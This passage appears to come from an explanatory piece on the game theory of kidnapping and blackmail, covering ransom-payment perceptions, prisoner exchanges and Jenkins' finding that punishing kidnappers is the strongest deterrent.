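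Even governments that refuse to pay ransoms can appear to have paid. In 2014, al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis after negotiations by Qatar, which had reportedly helped to arrange ransoms for Europeans. Everyone involved denied that any money was paid, but other kidnappers could not be sure. The United States has also traded prisoners to the Taliban for a captured soldier. Officials consider this a wartime exchange rather than a concession to terrorists, but a kidnapper may not see the difference.

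**Punishing the attacker.** Jenkins found that what happened to the kidnappers had the strongest influence on kidnapping. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms, sometimes with help from the FBI, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers and the courts punish them severely. This fits the threatener's condition. If the threatener in the blackmail game also expects to lose 20 through punishment, whether or not the target pays, refusing 38% of the time is enough to deter it, compared with 78% before. If it expects to lose 39 or more, even a target that would always pay receives no threats.
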